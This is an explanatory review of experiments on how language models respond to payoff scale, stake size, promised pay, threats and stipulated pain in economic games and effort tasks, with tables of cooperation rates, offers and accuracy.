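At k = 1, defecting saves a player 2 points if the partner cooperates and 4 if the partner defects. At k = 10, it saves 20 or 40. In a single round, a player who cares only about its own penalty should defect at either scale, although both players would do better if both cooperated.

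The players knew the game would last ten rounds. Two selfish players will both defect in the tenth round because nothing follows it. Cooperating in the ninth round therefore can't win cooperation in the tenth, so they will defect in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each player ends up with 60k penalty points instead of the 20k they would have received if both had always cooperated. A player might still cooperate for a while if it doubts that its partner reasons this way, but k doesn't affect that choice either, because it multiplies the payoffs of every plan equally.

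All this assumes that the agent cares only about the stated penalties. Suppose a player dislikes betraying its partner as much as receiving 3 penalty points. In a single round against a cooperating partner, it would rationally cooperate at k = 1, where betrayal reduces its penalty by 2 points, and defect at k = 10, where betrayal reduces it by 20. The penalties must also work as utilities, which amounts of money often do not.

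Han and colleagues told each model to minimise its total penalty, which removes the second problem for a model that follows the instruction. They acknowledge that the first problem remains, because the interrogation story and a line about the player's character stay the same while the numbers grow.

### Ten thousand games

Han and colleagues had each of five models play against a copy of itself at ten scales, from k = 0.01 to k = 1,000. They ran the game in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, with four pairings of player personalities, and repeated each condition ten times, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. All five models were small or non-reasoning versions, so the results may not hold for the strongest models. The table shows how often the models cooperated, as a percentage of decisions, at eight of the ten scales.

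| k | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.9 | 37.1 | 42.7 | 45.2 | 44.4 | 40.7 | 40.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 54.0 | 64.4 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 63.7 | 66.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 69.4 | 87.2 | 80.0 | 77.4 | 71.0 | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 49.4 | 45.5 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 39.9 | 41.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 81.5 | 63.0 | 80.9 | 91.0 | 65.4 | 86.5 |

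Claude's cooperation rate stayed between 37% and 45%, while Grok's ranged from 27% to 91%. Even Claude's narrow range is wider than chance would usually produce. Much of the effect appeared on the opening move, when the players had no history to react to. Grok's cooperation rate on that move varied by 76 percentage points across the scales.

The models also responded differently. GPT and Grok cooperated more at large scales than at tiny ones, Qwen cooperated slightly less, and Claude and Gemini showed no steady trend. The average across the five models hides most of these differences, varying by only 15 points.

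A fixed dislike of betrayal can't explain these results, because it should matter less as the penalties grow, and cooperation should fall. Qwen's cooperation did fall slightly, but GPT's and Grok's rose.

Random error doesn't explain this either. Under the logit rule, a player facing tiny penalties should choose almost at random, then favour one action more and more as k grows. But Gemini already cooperated 79% of the time at the smallest scale, and Grok went from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating. Han and colleagues also simulated a population of players who tend to copy others with better scores. There, raising k has exactly the same effect as raising the precision β, and by k = 100 nearly every player always defected. But in the models' games, the share of players whose moves most resembled constant defection fell from 44% at the smallest scale to 28% at the largest.

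Grok's results are the hardest to reconcile with any attitude to stakes. It cooperated 82% of the time at k = 0.25, 63% at k = 0.5 and 81% at k = 1, then dropped to 65% at k = 100 and recovered at k = 1,000. Each figure comes from 200 games, and the swings are much larger than the sampling error. Grok seems to be reacting to the particular numbers, because it is hard to imagine why an agent, whether it likes or dislikes high stakes, would treat penalties of 1, 3 and 5 so differently from penalties half or twice as large.

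Han and colleagues suggest that part of the cause may be how models represent numbers, since fractions are rare as payoffs and are split into tokens differently from whole numbers. When they gave Gemini penalties written with three decimal places instead of two, cooperation changed by about one point, whereas moving from k = 0.1 to k = 1 in the three-decimal format changed it by almost ten. Trailing zeros therefore don't explain the effect, but other features of the numbers could. Large numbers may also cause problems. In Wang and colleagues' budget experiments, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B chose less consistently at higher stakes.

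Results also differed by prompt language. Grok's cooperation ranged from 14% to 100% in English but only from 39% to 77% in Chinese. We can't attribute this to language alone, because the Chinese and Arabic prompts described the payoffs as penalties but told the models to maximise their reward. Han and colleagues reused these prompts from an earlier experiment and kept the mistake. Comparing scales within each language is still fair, because the wording stayed the same.

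### Selfish players who cooperate

Each prompt also told the model either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At k = 0.01 and k = 0.1, all five models cooperated less when told they were cooperative than when told they were selfish, the opposite of what one would expect. The table gives cooperation under the cooperative prompt minus cooperation under the selfish one, in percentage points.

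| | k = 0.1 or less | k = 0.25 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Han and colleagues think Qwen and Grok most likely reversed the instruction at every scale because "cooperate" is ambiguous in the story. A suspect who "cooperates" may be helping his partner, or he may be helping the police and so betraying his partner. This doesn't explain why Claude and Gemini reversed the instruction only when the numbers were small.

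Alternatively, the models may sometimes have mistaken penalties for rewards. If the numbers in the table at k = 1 were rewards, a selfish player would choose the option labelled "cooperate", because it would earn 10 instead of 6 if the other player defected and 2 instead of 0 if the other player cooperated. A cooperative player would choose "defect", because if both players did so, each would get 6 instead of 2. The misreading turns the game into another prisoner's dilemma with the two actions swapped, which would produce the reversal.

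*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, December 2025), the smaller study that the 2026 experiment extends, provides some support for this. It used three models, two languages and scales of 0.1, 1 and 10. Huynh and colleagues thought that Claude 3.5 Haiku had tried to maximise its penalties when it played in Vietnamese at the 0.1 scale. The mistake is easy to make, and Huynh and colleagues themselves ranked 10 as the best outcome and 0 as the worst when they set out the payoffs, as if the numbers were rewards. Neither study reports checking whether the models understood the game, for example by asking them before play began which option carried the lower penalty.

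In the 2025 study, too, some models responded to the size of the penalties in opposite ways. GPT-4o defected more as the penalties shrank, Mistral Large defected more as they grew, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern.

The same three models responded more sensibly to changes in how much a player lost by cooperating. In a three-player public goods game, each player could contribute 10 points to a pool that was multiplied by 1.1, 2 or 2.9. After getting back its share of the return on those points, a contributing player lost 6.3, 3.3 or 0.3 points, respectively. The models generally contributed more when the loss was smaller. An agent with some concern for the group should do the same, though a selfish one would never contribute.

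### When fairness becomes expensive

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. Otherwise, both get nothing. A responder who wants only money accepts any positive offer, so a proposer who also wants only money, and expects this, offers the smallest amount possible. In the standard dictator game, the second player cannot reject the offer, so a selfish dictator gives nothing.

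People are usually more generous. Proposers in the ultimatum game offer about 40% on average, and responders often reject offers below 20%. A 2011 meta-analysis by Christoph Engel put the average gift in the dictator game at 28%.

Selfish players are predicted to behave the same way at any stake, but players who care about fairness may have good reason to change their behavior as the stake grows. Suppose a responder would give up as much as $5 to punish a greedy proposer. She rejects an offer of 20% of $10, because that costs her only $2, but accepts 20% of $10,000, because rejecting it would cost her $2,000. A proposer who foresees this can offer a smaller share when the stake is large.

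Under other preferences for fairness, raising the stakes should not change the share offered. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a responder who accepts a share s of a pot of size k gets utility k[s − b(1 − 2s)], as long as s is at most half. Here b is the weight the responder puts on getting less than the proposer. At the human average of b = 0.49, this utility is positive when s is above about 25%, whatever the size of the pot. A proposer could also reasonably offer a larger share at high stakes if the risk of losing a large sum makes him more cautious. The share can therefore rationally fall, stay constant or rise as the stakes grow, but a share that rises and falls repeatedly is much harder to justify.

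*Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) is the best-known human evidence at very high stakes. The researchers ran the ultimatum game in villages in northeast India with stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours' wages. As the stakes rose, the average offer fell from 24% to 12% of the stake, and rejections approached zero. Only 24 proposers played for the largest sum, and the researchers wrote the instructions to encourage low offers so that they could observe how people responded to them.

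*Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) pooled 31 studies with 3,233 participants. Han and colleagues cite it as evidence that people give a slightly smaller share in both games as stakes grow. *Proportion offered in the dictator and ultimatum games decreases with amount* also reports a decrease in both games, in an online sample.

### Ten models and up to 200,000 rupees

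Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, gave ten models the instructions from the Indian experiment and added a stake of 200,000 rupees. The models played only as proposers, and each gave up to 300 answers at each stake in each game. The table gives the average ultimatum offer as a percentage of the stake.

| Stake in rupees | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
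|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in India | 24.2 | 17.4 | 14.4 | 12.1 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.5 | 38.9 | 38.7 | 28.1 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4 | 16.7 | 18.2 | 32.1 | 25.3 | 20.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35.4 | 35.5 | 37.3 | 28.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.7 | 44.3 | 42.6 | 41.8 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.8 | 34.6 | 36.6 | 36.9 | 34.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
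| Kimi K1.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 19.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 7.8 | 13.5 | 12.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 |

(The study's list of model identifiers gives GPT-5 for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 for Opus 4.1.)

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a smaller share each time the stake rose, and Polachek and colleagues suggest that it may be taking the value of the stake into account. The fall could be mostly arithmetic. One rupee is 5% of 20 rupees but 0.5% of 200, so a model that always offers about the smallest whole amount will seem less generous as the stake grows. Most of Gemini's fall occurs between those two stakes. Kimi's average offers at the same stakes are exactly 5% and 0.5%, with no variation, so it offered one rupee every time. However, it then offered 19% of 2,000 rupees and 0.5% of 20,000.

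A regression can make erratic behaviour look human. In the fitted slope for people, a tenfold rise in the stake lowers the offer by about 4.6 percentage points. The figure for Opus 4.1 is 4.4, although its actual offers jumped from 23% to 37%, dropped to 8% and then rose again. Its response also depended on the prompt, which began by asking the model to answer as if it were human. When Polachek and colleagues repeated this request near the end, Opus offered more overall and its response to a tenfold rise shrank to about half a percentage point.

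In the dictator game the other player cannot refuse, so comparing it with the ultimatum game shows whether a proposer is generous or only afraid of refusal. Five models usually gave more as dictators than they offered in the ultimatum game, the opposite of what a money-maximiser would do. GPT-4 gave away about 49% as a dictator but offered only 23% on average in the ultimatum game. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models did not grasp the threat of refusal. The instructions may also have contributed. In both games, the model was told that the smallest offer would leave it with the most money, but the ultimatum instructions included a long argument for this and stressed that a responder who wanted money should accept, which could have persuaded a model to offer less.

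Some models that seem stable in the ultimatum game are erratic in the dictator game, where the responder can't refuse. GPT-5.1 offered between 42% and 50% at every stake in the ultimatum game. As a dictator, it gave 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 and 47% of 200,000. Sonnet 4.5 as a dictator gave exactly half at the two lowest stakes and at the highest, but 20% of 2,000 rupees and an average of 35% of 20,000. It gave the same answer all 300 times at 2,000 rupees, so the drop isn't noise. An even split costs more as the stakes rise, which could explain why the models gave a smaller share of 2,000 rupees, but not why they gave about half of 200,000.

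Polachek and colleagues also told some proposers that they already had 493 rupees. Having earned money beforehand made little difference to what people in India offered, but nine of the ten models offered less when the prompt mentioned this wealth. GPT-4's offers fell by an estimated 15 points in the regression. This could be rational, since a richer proposer can better afford to risk a refusal.

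### Playing for oneself or for a client

In a working paper from the University of Chicago, *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play the ultimatum game with stakes from $10 to $10,000. Each model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or an AI. They also asked each model for the smallest share a responder should accept. The table gives percentages of the stake and the change in percentage points when the stake rises tenfold.

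| | Average offer | Change in offer | Smallest acceptable share | Change in that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1 | −5.1 | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | +5.7 | 11.8 | −5.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | +0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | −13.2 | 36.3 | −4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | −9.3 | 10.0 | +2.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | −5.5 | 46.7 | +0.4 |

Four models offered smaller shares at higher stakes, as people do. Three would accept smaller shares, which fits the idea that rejecting an unfair offer becomes too expensive. Gemma was unusual in that it would accept less at higher stakes but offered more. The larger offers were unnecessary if responders behaved as Gemma did.

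Gemma's average also combines opposite reactions. In a fit that lets the effect of the stake vary with who is playing, its offer falls by 15 points for each tenfold rise in the stake when it plays for itself against another AI, but rises by 29 points when it advises a person who faces an AI. Llama 3.3's offers also varied widely with its role. A simpler fit puts its offer against an AI at a $10 stake at about 92% when it plays for itself and 20% when it advises a person.

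Llama 3.2 and Mistral offered well over half on average. Araujo and Uhlig call this the "altruistic mode" and attribute it to training that rewards models for being helpful, but the models' explanations more often mention the risk of refusal. In one case, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and give an AI $9 to improve the chance of ending up with something. For someone who wants money, this makes sense only if an even split would be rejected more than 80% of the time, since otherwise a chance at $5 is worth at least as much on average as a certain $1. The smallest share Mistral would accept as a responder averaged 47%, which suggests that an even split would often be enough.

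A model may simply be generous when it gives away its own imaginary money, but giving away a client's money is harder to defend, at least when the client asked for help with "an economic problem" and showed no wish to be charitable.

To estimate what the models lost, Araujo and Uhlig assumed that people reject offers below 25% of the pot and that an AI rejects offers below the average minimum the same model had stated. With a pot of $100 and a human responder, the best offer is $25, which leaves the proposer $75. Offering $50 loses a third of that, and offering $10 loses all of it because the responder refuses. When the models played for themselves against an AI, the average loss ranged from 8% for GPT-5 mini to 96% for Llama 3.3.

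Some of these losses come from offers that were too low, which the measure also penalises. When GPT-5 mini advised a person facing an AI, it typically suggested giving almost nothing, yet it lost 96% of the possible payoff, so most of its offers must have fallen below a minimum of only about 1% or less. Against people, it lost about 60% when playing for itself, largely because many of its offers were below the assumed minimum of 25%. Araujo and Uhlig see the larger losses against people as possible evidence that training has made models too accommodating. That may be true of Llama 3.2 and Mistral, but GPT-5 mini's problem was offering too little.

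### Mistakes, tastes and unclear cases

A response to stakes is clearly a mistake when it conflicts with a goal the model was given. Grok's swings in the prisoner's dilemma are mistakes because the prompt told it to minimise its total penalty, and the scale of the penalties doesn't change how to do that. The reversed personas are also mistakes, though they may come from misunderstanding the game. Offering more than half on behalf of a client is a mistake too, if the client wants money and has no reason to expect an even split to fail.

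The instructions do not rule out the smaller offers that DeepSeek's 32B model and the two Llamas made at higher stakes, which could reflect a concern for fairness that weakens when being fair becomes too expensive. The smaller shares that DeepSeek, Gemma and Llama 3.2 were willing to accept are consistent with the same preference. A constant share is also reasonable, either because fairness matters in proportion to the stake or because a model that will never receive the money has no reason to treat $10 and $10,000 differently.

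Such a preference is impossible to distinguish from imitation in these experiments. People offer smaller shares when the stakes are high, and a model that has learned this from its training text would do the same. Polachek and colleagues asked the models to answer as humans, which makes the two even harder to distinguish. Ultimatum offers also depend on both generosity and a guess about what the other player will accept, and a model can guess wrong without being confused about its own values.

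Changing the numbers and the stakes separately would help show which of them a model responds to. An experimenter could describe the same pot as $10 or 1,000 cents, then compare 1,000 cents with $1,000. A model that gives a different share of 1,000 cents than of $10 is reacting to the size of the number, which no preference about money can justify. If it treats those two alike but gives a smaller share of $1,000, it is at least responding to the value of the stake. Han and colleagues propose a related test for the prisoner's dilemma that would remove the numbers and describe each outcome only as best, second best and so on.

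## Whether promised pay and threats improve performance

A fine for lying or a larger pot of money can change which action pays best, but an employer usually offers a bonus to get better work on the same job. The bonus works only if it makes the worker try harder and the extra effort improves the work. Either step can fail, in both people and models.

### What pay does for people

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much people earned for good performance. Most often, pay made no difference to average performance. It helped most with tasks where attention and patience improve results. In a 1969 experiment by Kahneman and Peavler, people who had learned pairs such as "3-frogs" remembered 55% of the nouns when a right answer earned 5 cents, and 18% when it earned 1 cent. Pay could also make performance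 worse. In a 1986 experiment, students predicted who had won honours, using a formula that they knew was right 70% of the time. Unpaid students mostly used the formula and got 66% right. Students who earned 10 cents for each right answer tended to use their own judgement instead, and got 63% right.

Economists usually explain the effect of pay by comparing the benefit of effort with its cost. Thinking hard is tiring, often dull, and takes time that a person could spend on something else. Let q(e) be the chance of a right answer with effort e, w the pay for a right answer, and c(e) the cost of the effort. The worker chooses e to maximise

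w × q(e) − c(e)

Suppose a person earns a bonus for answering a question correctly. Another minute of thought would raise her chance of being right from 60% to 70%, but she would pay 20 cents to avoid it. With a $1 bonus, the extra minute is worth only 10 cents to her, so she moves on. She will keep thinking only if the bonus is more than $2. No bonus will improve her answer if the question is so easy or so hard that the extra minute doesn't help, or if she would have spent the minute anyway because she enjoys puzzles. Camerer and Hogarth add that performance depends on "cognitive capital", the skills a person brings to the task, which pay can rarely build in an afternoon.

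People can therefore try harder without performing better. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested 1,236 students in Nairobi on four common errors of reasoning. Very high stakes made the students take 40% longer to respond but hardly improved their answers.

*Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports that a very small payment can lead to worse performance than none. In the study, 160 students in Haifa took a test of 50 questions. Those who earned nothing per right answer got 28.4 right on average, compared with 23.1 for those who earned 0.1 shekel (about 3 US cents), 34.7 for those who earned 1 shekel and 34.1 for those who earned 3. The cost-benefit formula can't explain the drop, because it never predicts less effort for more pay. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that any mention of money makes people see the task as commercial, and 0.1 shekel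 is then a poor wage. The evidence for the drop is not overwhelming (p = 0.09), and much of the drop came from students who barely tried. Eleven of the 40 students on the smallest payment got fewer than 16 right, compared with six of the 40 who earned nothing per answer.

Few people expected this. Another 53 students each earned 1 shekel for every question that a test-taker got right, and could pay the test-taker a tenth of that. Of these, 46 chose to pay, which probably led to fewer right answers.

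### What effort could mean in a model

A language model does not tire, and nobody has shown that a longer answer is a burden to it. The nearest thing it has to effort is the work it does before it answers, such as writing a longer chain of thought, checking a result or running more tests. The user pays for this computation. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the median share of reasoning in the cost of generated text at 94.7% for runs that used reasoning.

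Many developers now let the user choose an effort level. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared these levels in eight models on mathematics, science questions, programming and work in a computer terminal. On terminal tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest tested levels, it averaged 6.6 verification steps at the lowest and 12.3 at the highest. But on tasks that every level solved, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of the 89 terminal tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high, though this difference could be chance because each task ran only once per level.

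*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the reasoning-effort setting barely changed the length of two models' reasoning on arithmetic. It interprets the setting as an upper limit, with training largely determining how much reasoning a model uses on each problem. On this view, a model's effort depends more on training than on what it is offered for a task, though a promise of pay could still affect it.

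The length of a model's reasoning is also an imperfect measure of effort. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that, in three small Qwen3 models, length mattered mainly on questions a model could solve only some of the time. Accuracy on those questions was highest near the usual length of the model's correct answers and fell when the reasoning was much shorter or longer. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) proposes measuring effort by the share of tokens for which the network's prediction keeps changing until its later layers.

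A good test of promised pay would therefore use questions that the model sometimes gets right, let it reason for longer, and record whether it does.

### Tips and death threats

Offering chatbots money began as a trick among users. In early 2023, developers who wanted ChatGPT to obey long lists of rules found that adding a threat of death seemed to help. In a widely shared later comparison, GPT-4 wrote longer explanations when the prompt offered a tip, though longer explanations are not necessarily better.

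In an informal test in early 2024, GPT-3.5 had to write stories of exactly 200 characters. Some prompts offered cash, concert tickets or world peace, and others threatened a fine or death. Tips of $500 and $100,000 brought the stories somewhat closer to the target length, while a tip of $1,000 raised the average length. Most of the differences could have been due to chance. In a second test, GPT-4 wrote a news article under each of 100 combinations of tips and threats and then graded the articles. The grades showed no pattern, and one of the best articles came from a prompt with no tip or threat. With so many combinations and only one article for each, some were bound to look effective by chance.

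### Fifty cents per correct answer

*Artificial Effort*, from May 2026, is a much larger test, with eight tasks that economists commonly use to measure human effort. The researchers sent 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a screenshot of each task and counted only exact answers as correct. Each model did each task 20 times under every prompt. The table gives average accuracy under the neutral prompt.

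| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add three numbers | 100% |
| Find two numbers in a grid that sum to 10 | 97.6% |
| Decode digits into letters | 94.1% |
| Continue a number sequence | 90.0% |
| Transcribe distorted text | 77.4% |
| Copy a string of special characters | 37.0% |
| Count the zeros in a table | 27.2% |
| Solve a 6 × 6 Sudoku | 25.0% |

Two of the other four prompts promised $0.50 for each correct answer, and two stated that there was no pay. One prompt in each pair also told the model that it was a human participant in an experiment. Without the human role, average accuracy was 68.1% with no pay and 68.6% with pay. With the human role, it was 68.6% whether or not pay was promised. Average accuracy with the neutral prompt was 68.5%.

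Each prompt produced 3,680 answers, so the average is fairly precise. A rough calculation from the study's standard errors suggests that pay could have raised accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points. Several of the printed p-values exceed 1, which is impossible, but this calculation doesn't use them. Results for one model on one task are much less certain, because each model attempted each task only 20 times under each prompt. If a model gets half its answers right, its accuracy will often differ by 15 points between two runs of the same prompt.

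The four easiest tasks, half the total, left little room for improvement. Even if pay had led every model to perfect scores on them, the overall average would have risen by only 2.3 points. Average scores on the three hardest tasks were very low, but Gemini 3.1 Pro counted the zeros correctly 85% of the time, and GPT-5.2 solved 85% of the Sudokus. At least some models could therefore have improved on tasks they sometimes failed.

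The limit on output is a more serious problem. Reasoning and answer together could not exceed 2,048 tokens, and the researchers counted any longer response as wrong. In *The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B solved 93.1% of school mathematics problems without a chain of thought and 56.9% with one when output was limited to 512 tokens, because most of the chains ran out of space. Accuracy with a chain of thought caught up only when the limit was raised to 2,048 tokens, and on harder problems it was still lower at that limit (54.8% against 68.4%). If a promise of $0.50 did make a model reason for longer about a Sudoku, the extra reasoning could have pushed its response over the limit, and the response would then have been counted as wrong.

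*Artificial Effort* also set the effort level to high wherever a model allowed it, and every prompt already asked for answers "as accurately as possible", so promising pay could add little. The study reports token counts only for the neutral prompt, so it can't show whether pay changed how much the models reasoned without changing their scores.

The amount of reasoning a model does varies with its effort setting and can vary with the prompt, so *Artificial Effort* goes beyond its data when it concludes that models have "no effort margin to adjust" and always work at their maximum. The paper also suggests that researchers could detect chatbots posing as human participants by checking whether pay affects their performance. But Camerer and Hogarth found that pay often makes no difference to people's performance either, so the check would flag many real people.

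### A thousand dollars for open-ended work

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found that motivational prompts have effects, though mostly not on the quality of the work. The researchers tested five models from 2024, none of them reasoning models. The 1,305 tasks ranged from explaining computer code to counting from one to a billion. Before each task, the researchers added one of ten short passages or nothing. One passage promised a $1,000 reward for success. Others threatened punishment, praised the model or said the task was meaningless. Another, called "futility", said the task was probably too difficult and that there was "no point in trying hard".

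When the researchers asked the models to rate their motivation from 0 to 100, the encouraging and threatening passages raised the ratings and the discouraging ones lowered them. The ratings were not random, since two ratings of the same task by the same model had an average correlation of 0.88.

The researchers also gave the models 1,500 pairs of tasks, with a passage added to one task in each pair, and told them to pick one task and do it. The table shows how often the models picked the task with the added passage.

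| | $1,000 reward | Punishment | Futility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7% | 43.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 83.7% | 75.6% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.0% | 78.6% | 0.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.1% | 50.4% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.9% | 62.5% | 2.4% |
| Average | 81.1% | 62.1% | 12.5% |

Without any passage, the figure was 50%. An agent that wanted money and found all tasks equally easy would always pick the one with the reward. But some tasks were impossible for a chatbot, and the reward depended on success, so a model could sometimes have good reason to turn it down. The threat is harder to interpret, because an agent that expects punishment for bad work should pick the other task, while one that expects punishment for leaving the task undone should pick the threatened one. The researchers stopped each model once it had chosen, so no model did the task it picked.

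In a separate experiment, the models did the tasks and GPT-4o graded the results. Both discouraging passages reliably lowered the grades for quality and effort and made the answers shorter. The encouraging passages helped some models but not others, and generally raised the grade for effort more than the overall grade. For every model except Llama, presenting the money as a possible loss worked better than presenting it as a gain. The models may be imitating people, who often respond more strongly to losses, or the loss wording may sound more serious.

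These grades are weaker evidence than scores on questions with exact answers. GPT-4o did the grading, and its own answers were among those graded. It had to judge effort from the finished text, where a long answer can easily look like a careful one. The researchers also cut off every answer at 1,000 tokens.

Motivation ratings and grades had a correlation of 0.33 across tasks. But a model may give a low rating to a task it can't do, such as counting to a billion, and then do it badly. That would produce the correlation even if motivation had no effect on performance.

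### Why pay can change the choice but not the work

Both sets of results can be true because choosing a task or reporting motivation requires less of a model than doing better work. To choose a task with a $1,000 reward, the model only has to take the money into account and name the task. To report more motivation, it only has to write a higher number. To do better work, it must have the necessary skill and not already be using it fully.

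The baselines also differed. Nahum and colleagues gave the models only the task, whereas *Artificial Effort* had already asked for accuracy and set effort to high. Longer or livelier writing can also raise the score of an open-ended essay, but not of an arithmetic answer.

Developers train chatbots to be helpful, so a model that gets no encouragement may already be doing close to its best. That would leave it more room to get worse than to improve, which would explain why discouragement has the more reliable effect. But the futility passage also comes close to an instruction, so a model that reads "no point in trying hard" and writes a short, careless answer may just be doing as the user suggests. Direct instructions can also improve answers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, answers written after a strong appeal for good performance won 76.8% of comparisons with answers written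 without one.

The choices don't show that the models considered how much money was offered. Nahum and colleagues offered only one amount, so a model that picked any task with a dollar sign would have produced the same results. Offering $1 for one task and $1,000 for the other would be a better test, as would paying $1,000 whichever task the model picked. Varying the payment for quality would also show whether models perform worse when pay is very low, as people do, which might happen if the models imitate people.

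### More points and more reasoning

Exams test more directly whether models work harder when more is at stake. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models sets of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems. The problems in each set shared a single limit on reasoning tokens, and the prompt told the model to maximise its total score. In one version, each problem was worth a random number of points from 1 to 15. The table shows how the tokens spent on a problem correlated with its points, its place in the exam and its difficulty. The correlations with place and difficulty come from exams in which every problem was worth the same.

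| | 5 problems | 10 problems | 20 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Later position | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |

A correlation near zero is reasonable when a model has enough tokens to solve every problem, because it should then spend what each problem needs, regardless of how much the problem is worth. But in the 20-problem exams, the five open models that the researchers ran themselves did substantial work on only 40% of the problems on average, and the two DeepSeek-V4 models did so on even fewer. A good exam-taker would have concentrated on problems that offered many points for little work, but the models mostly worked through the problems in order until they ran out of tokens.

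When the easy problems carried the most points, the two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower if the hard ones came first. Advising the models to plan their use of tokens made most of them attempt more problems, but it did not shift their effort towards those worth more points. In the longest exams, the correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08 for the five open models.

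The prompt made the points part of the goal, so indifference to imaginary money can't easily explain this failure. The models seem to have lacked the habit of choosing which problem to work on, much as the models in the penalty exams rarely considered whether to answer. The study did not include the strongest closed models, which may plan better.

Training can teach a model to connect a number in the prompt with effort. *e1* (2025) used "points" to tell a model how much effort to make. After suitable training, more points led to longer reasoning and more accurate answers, but training with only a small penalty for length did not have this effect. Because the model had learned in training what the number meant, this result gives no reason to expect that it would work harder if promised dollars.

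Users can rely more on the effort setting than on a promised tip, though the highest level is not always best. Sun and colleagues started at the lowest level and moved up only when a check showed that the answer was wrong. This solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest level, and it cost less for most of the closed models. The method requires a reliable way to check the answer, which is easier to find for a computer program than for an essay.

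## Whether outcomes a model prefers make it work harder

Dollars and exam points may be the wrong rewards for a language model, which can't spend money. Its choices between pairs of outcomes usually fit one fairly consistent ranking, and the outcomes near the top might motivate it better than $0.50 per answer. In the cost-benefit formula for effort, w would then be the utility of the outcome instead of the pay. A worker who would rather see 1,000 people cured than one, and whose effort makes either cure more likely, should work at least as hard to cure the 1,000 as to cure the one.

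### Giving up points to avoid pain

Earlier research used the prospect of pain or pleasure, instead of money, as an incentive. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, borrowed a method from animal studies, which test, for example, how much cold an animal will tolerate for better food. They told nine models to earn as many points as possible by picking 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. In one version, they added that picking 3 would also bring "a momentary feeling of pain" with a stated intensity from 1 to 10. In another, picking 2 would bring pleasure. They ran every prompt 50 times. When the prompt mentioned neither feeling, all nine models picked 3 every time.

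On the numerical pain scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly took the 3 points when the pain was mild and gave up a point when it was severe. Each extra level of pain divided GPT-4o's odds of picking 3 by about five. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain but almost never gave up a point for pleasure. Keeling and colleagues think training models to be harmless probably explains such absolute rules.

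Some models reacted to the wording more than to the pain it described. On a verbal scale, Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but took the 3 points when the pain was "excruciating", which was meant to be worse. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in about three quarters of the runs with "extremely intense" pain but in fewer than a tenth of those with "excruciating" pain.

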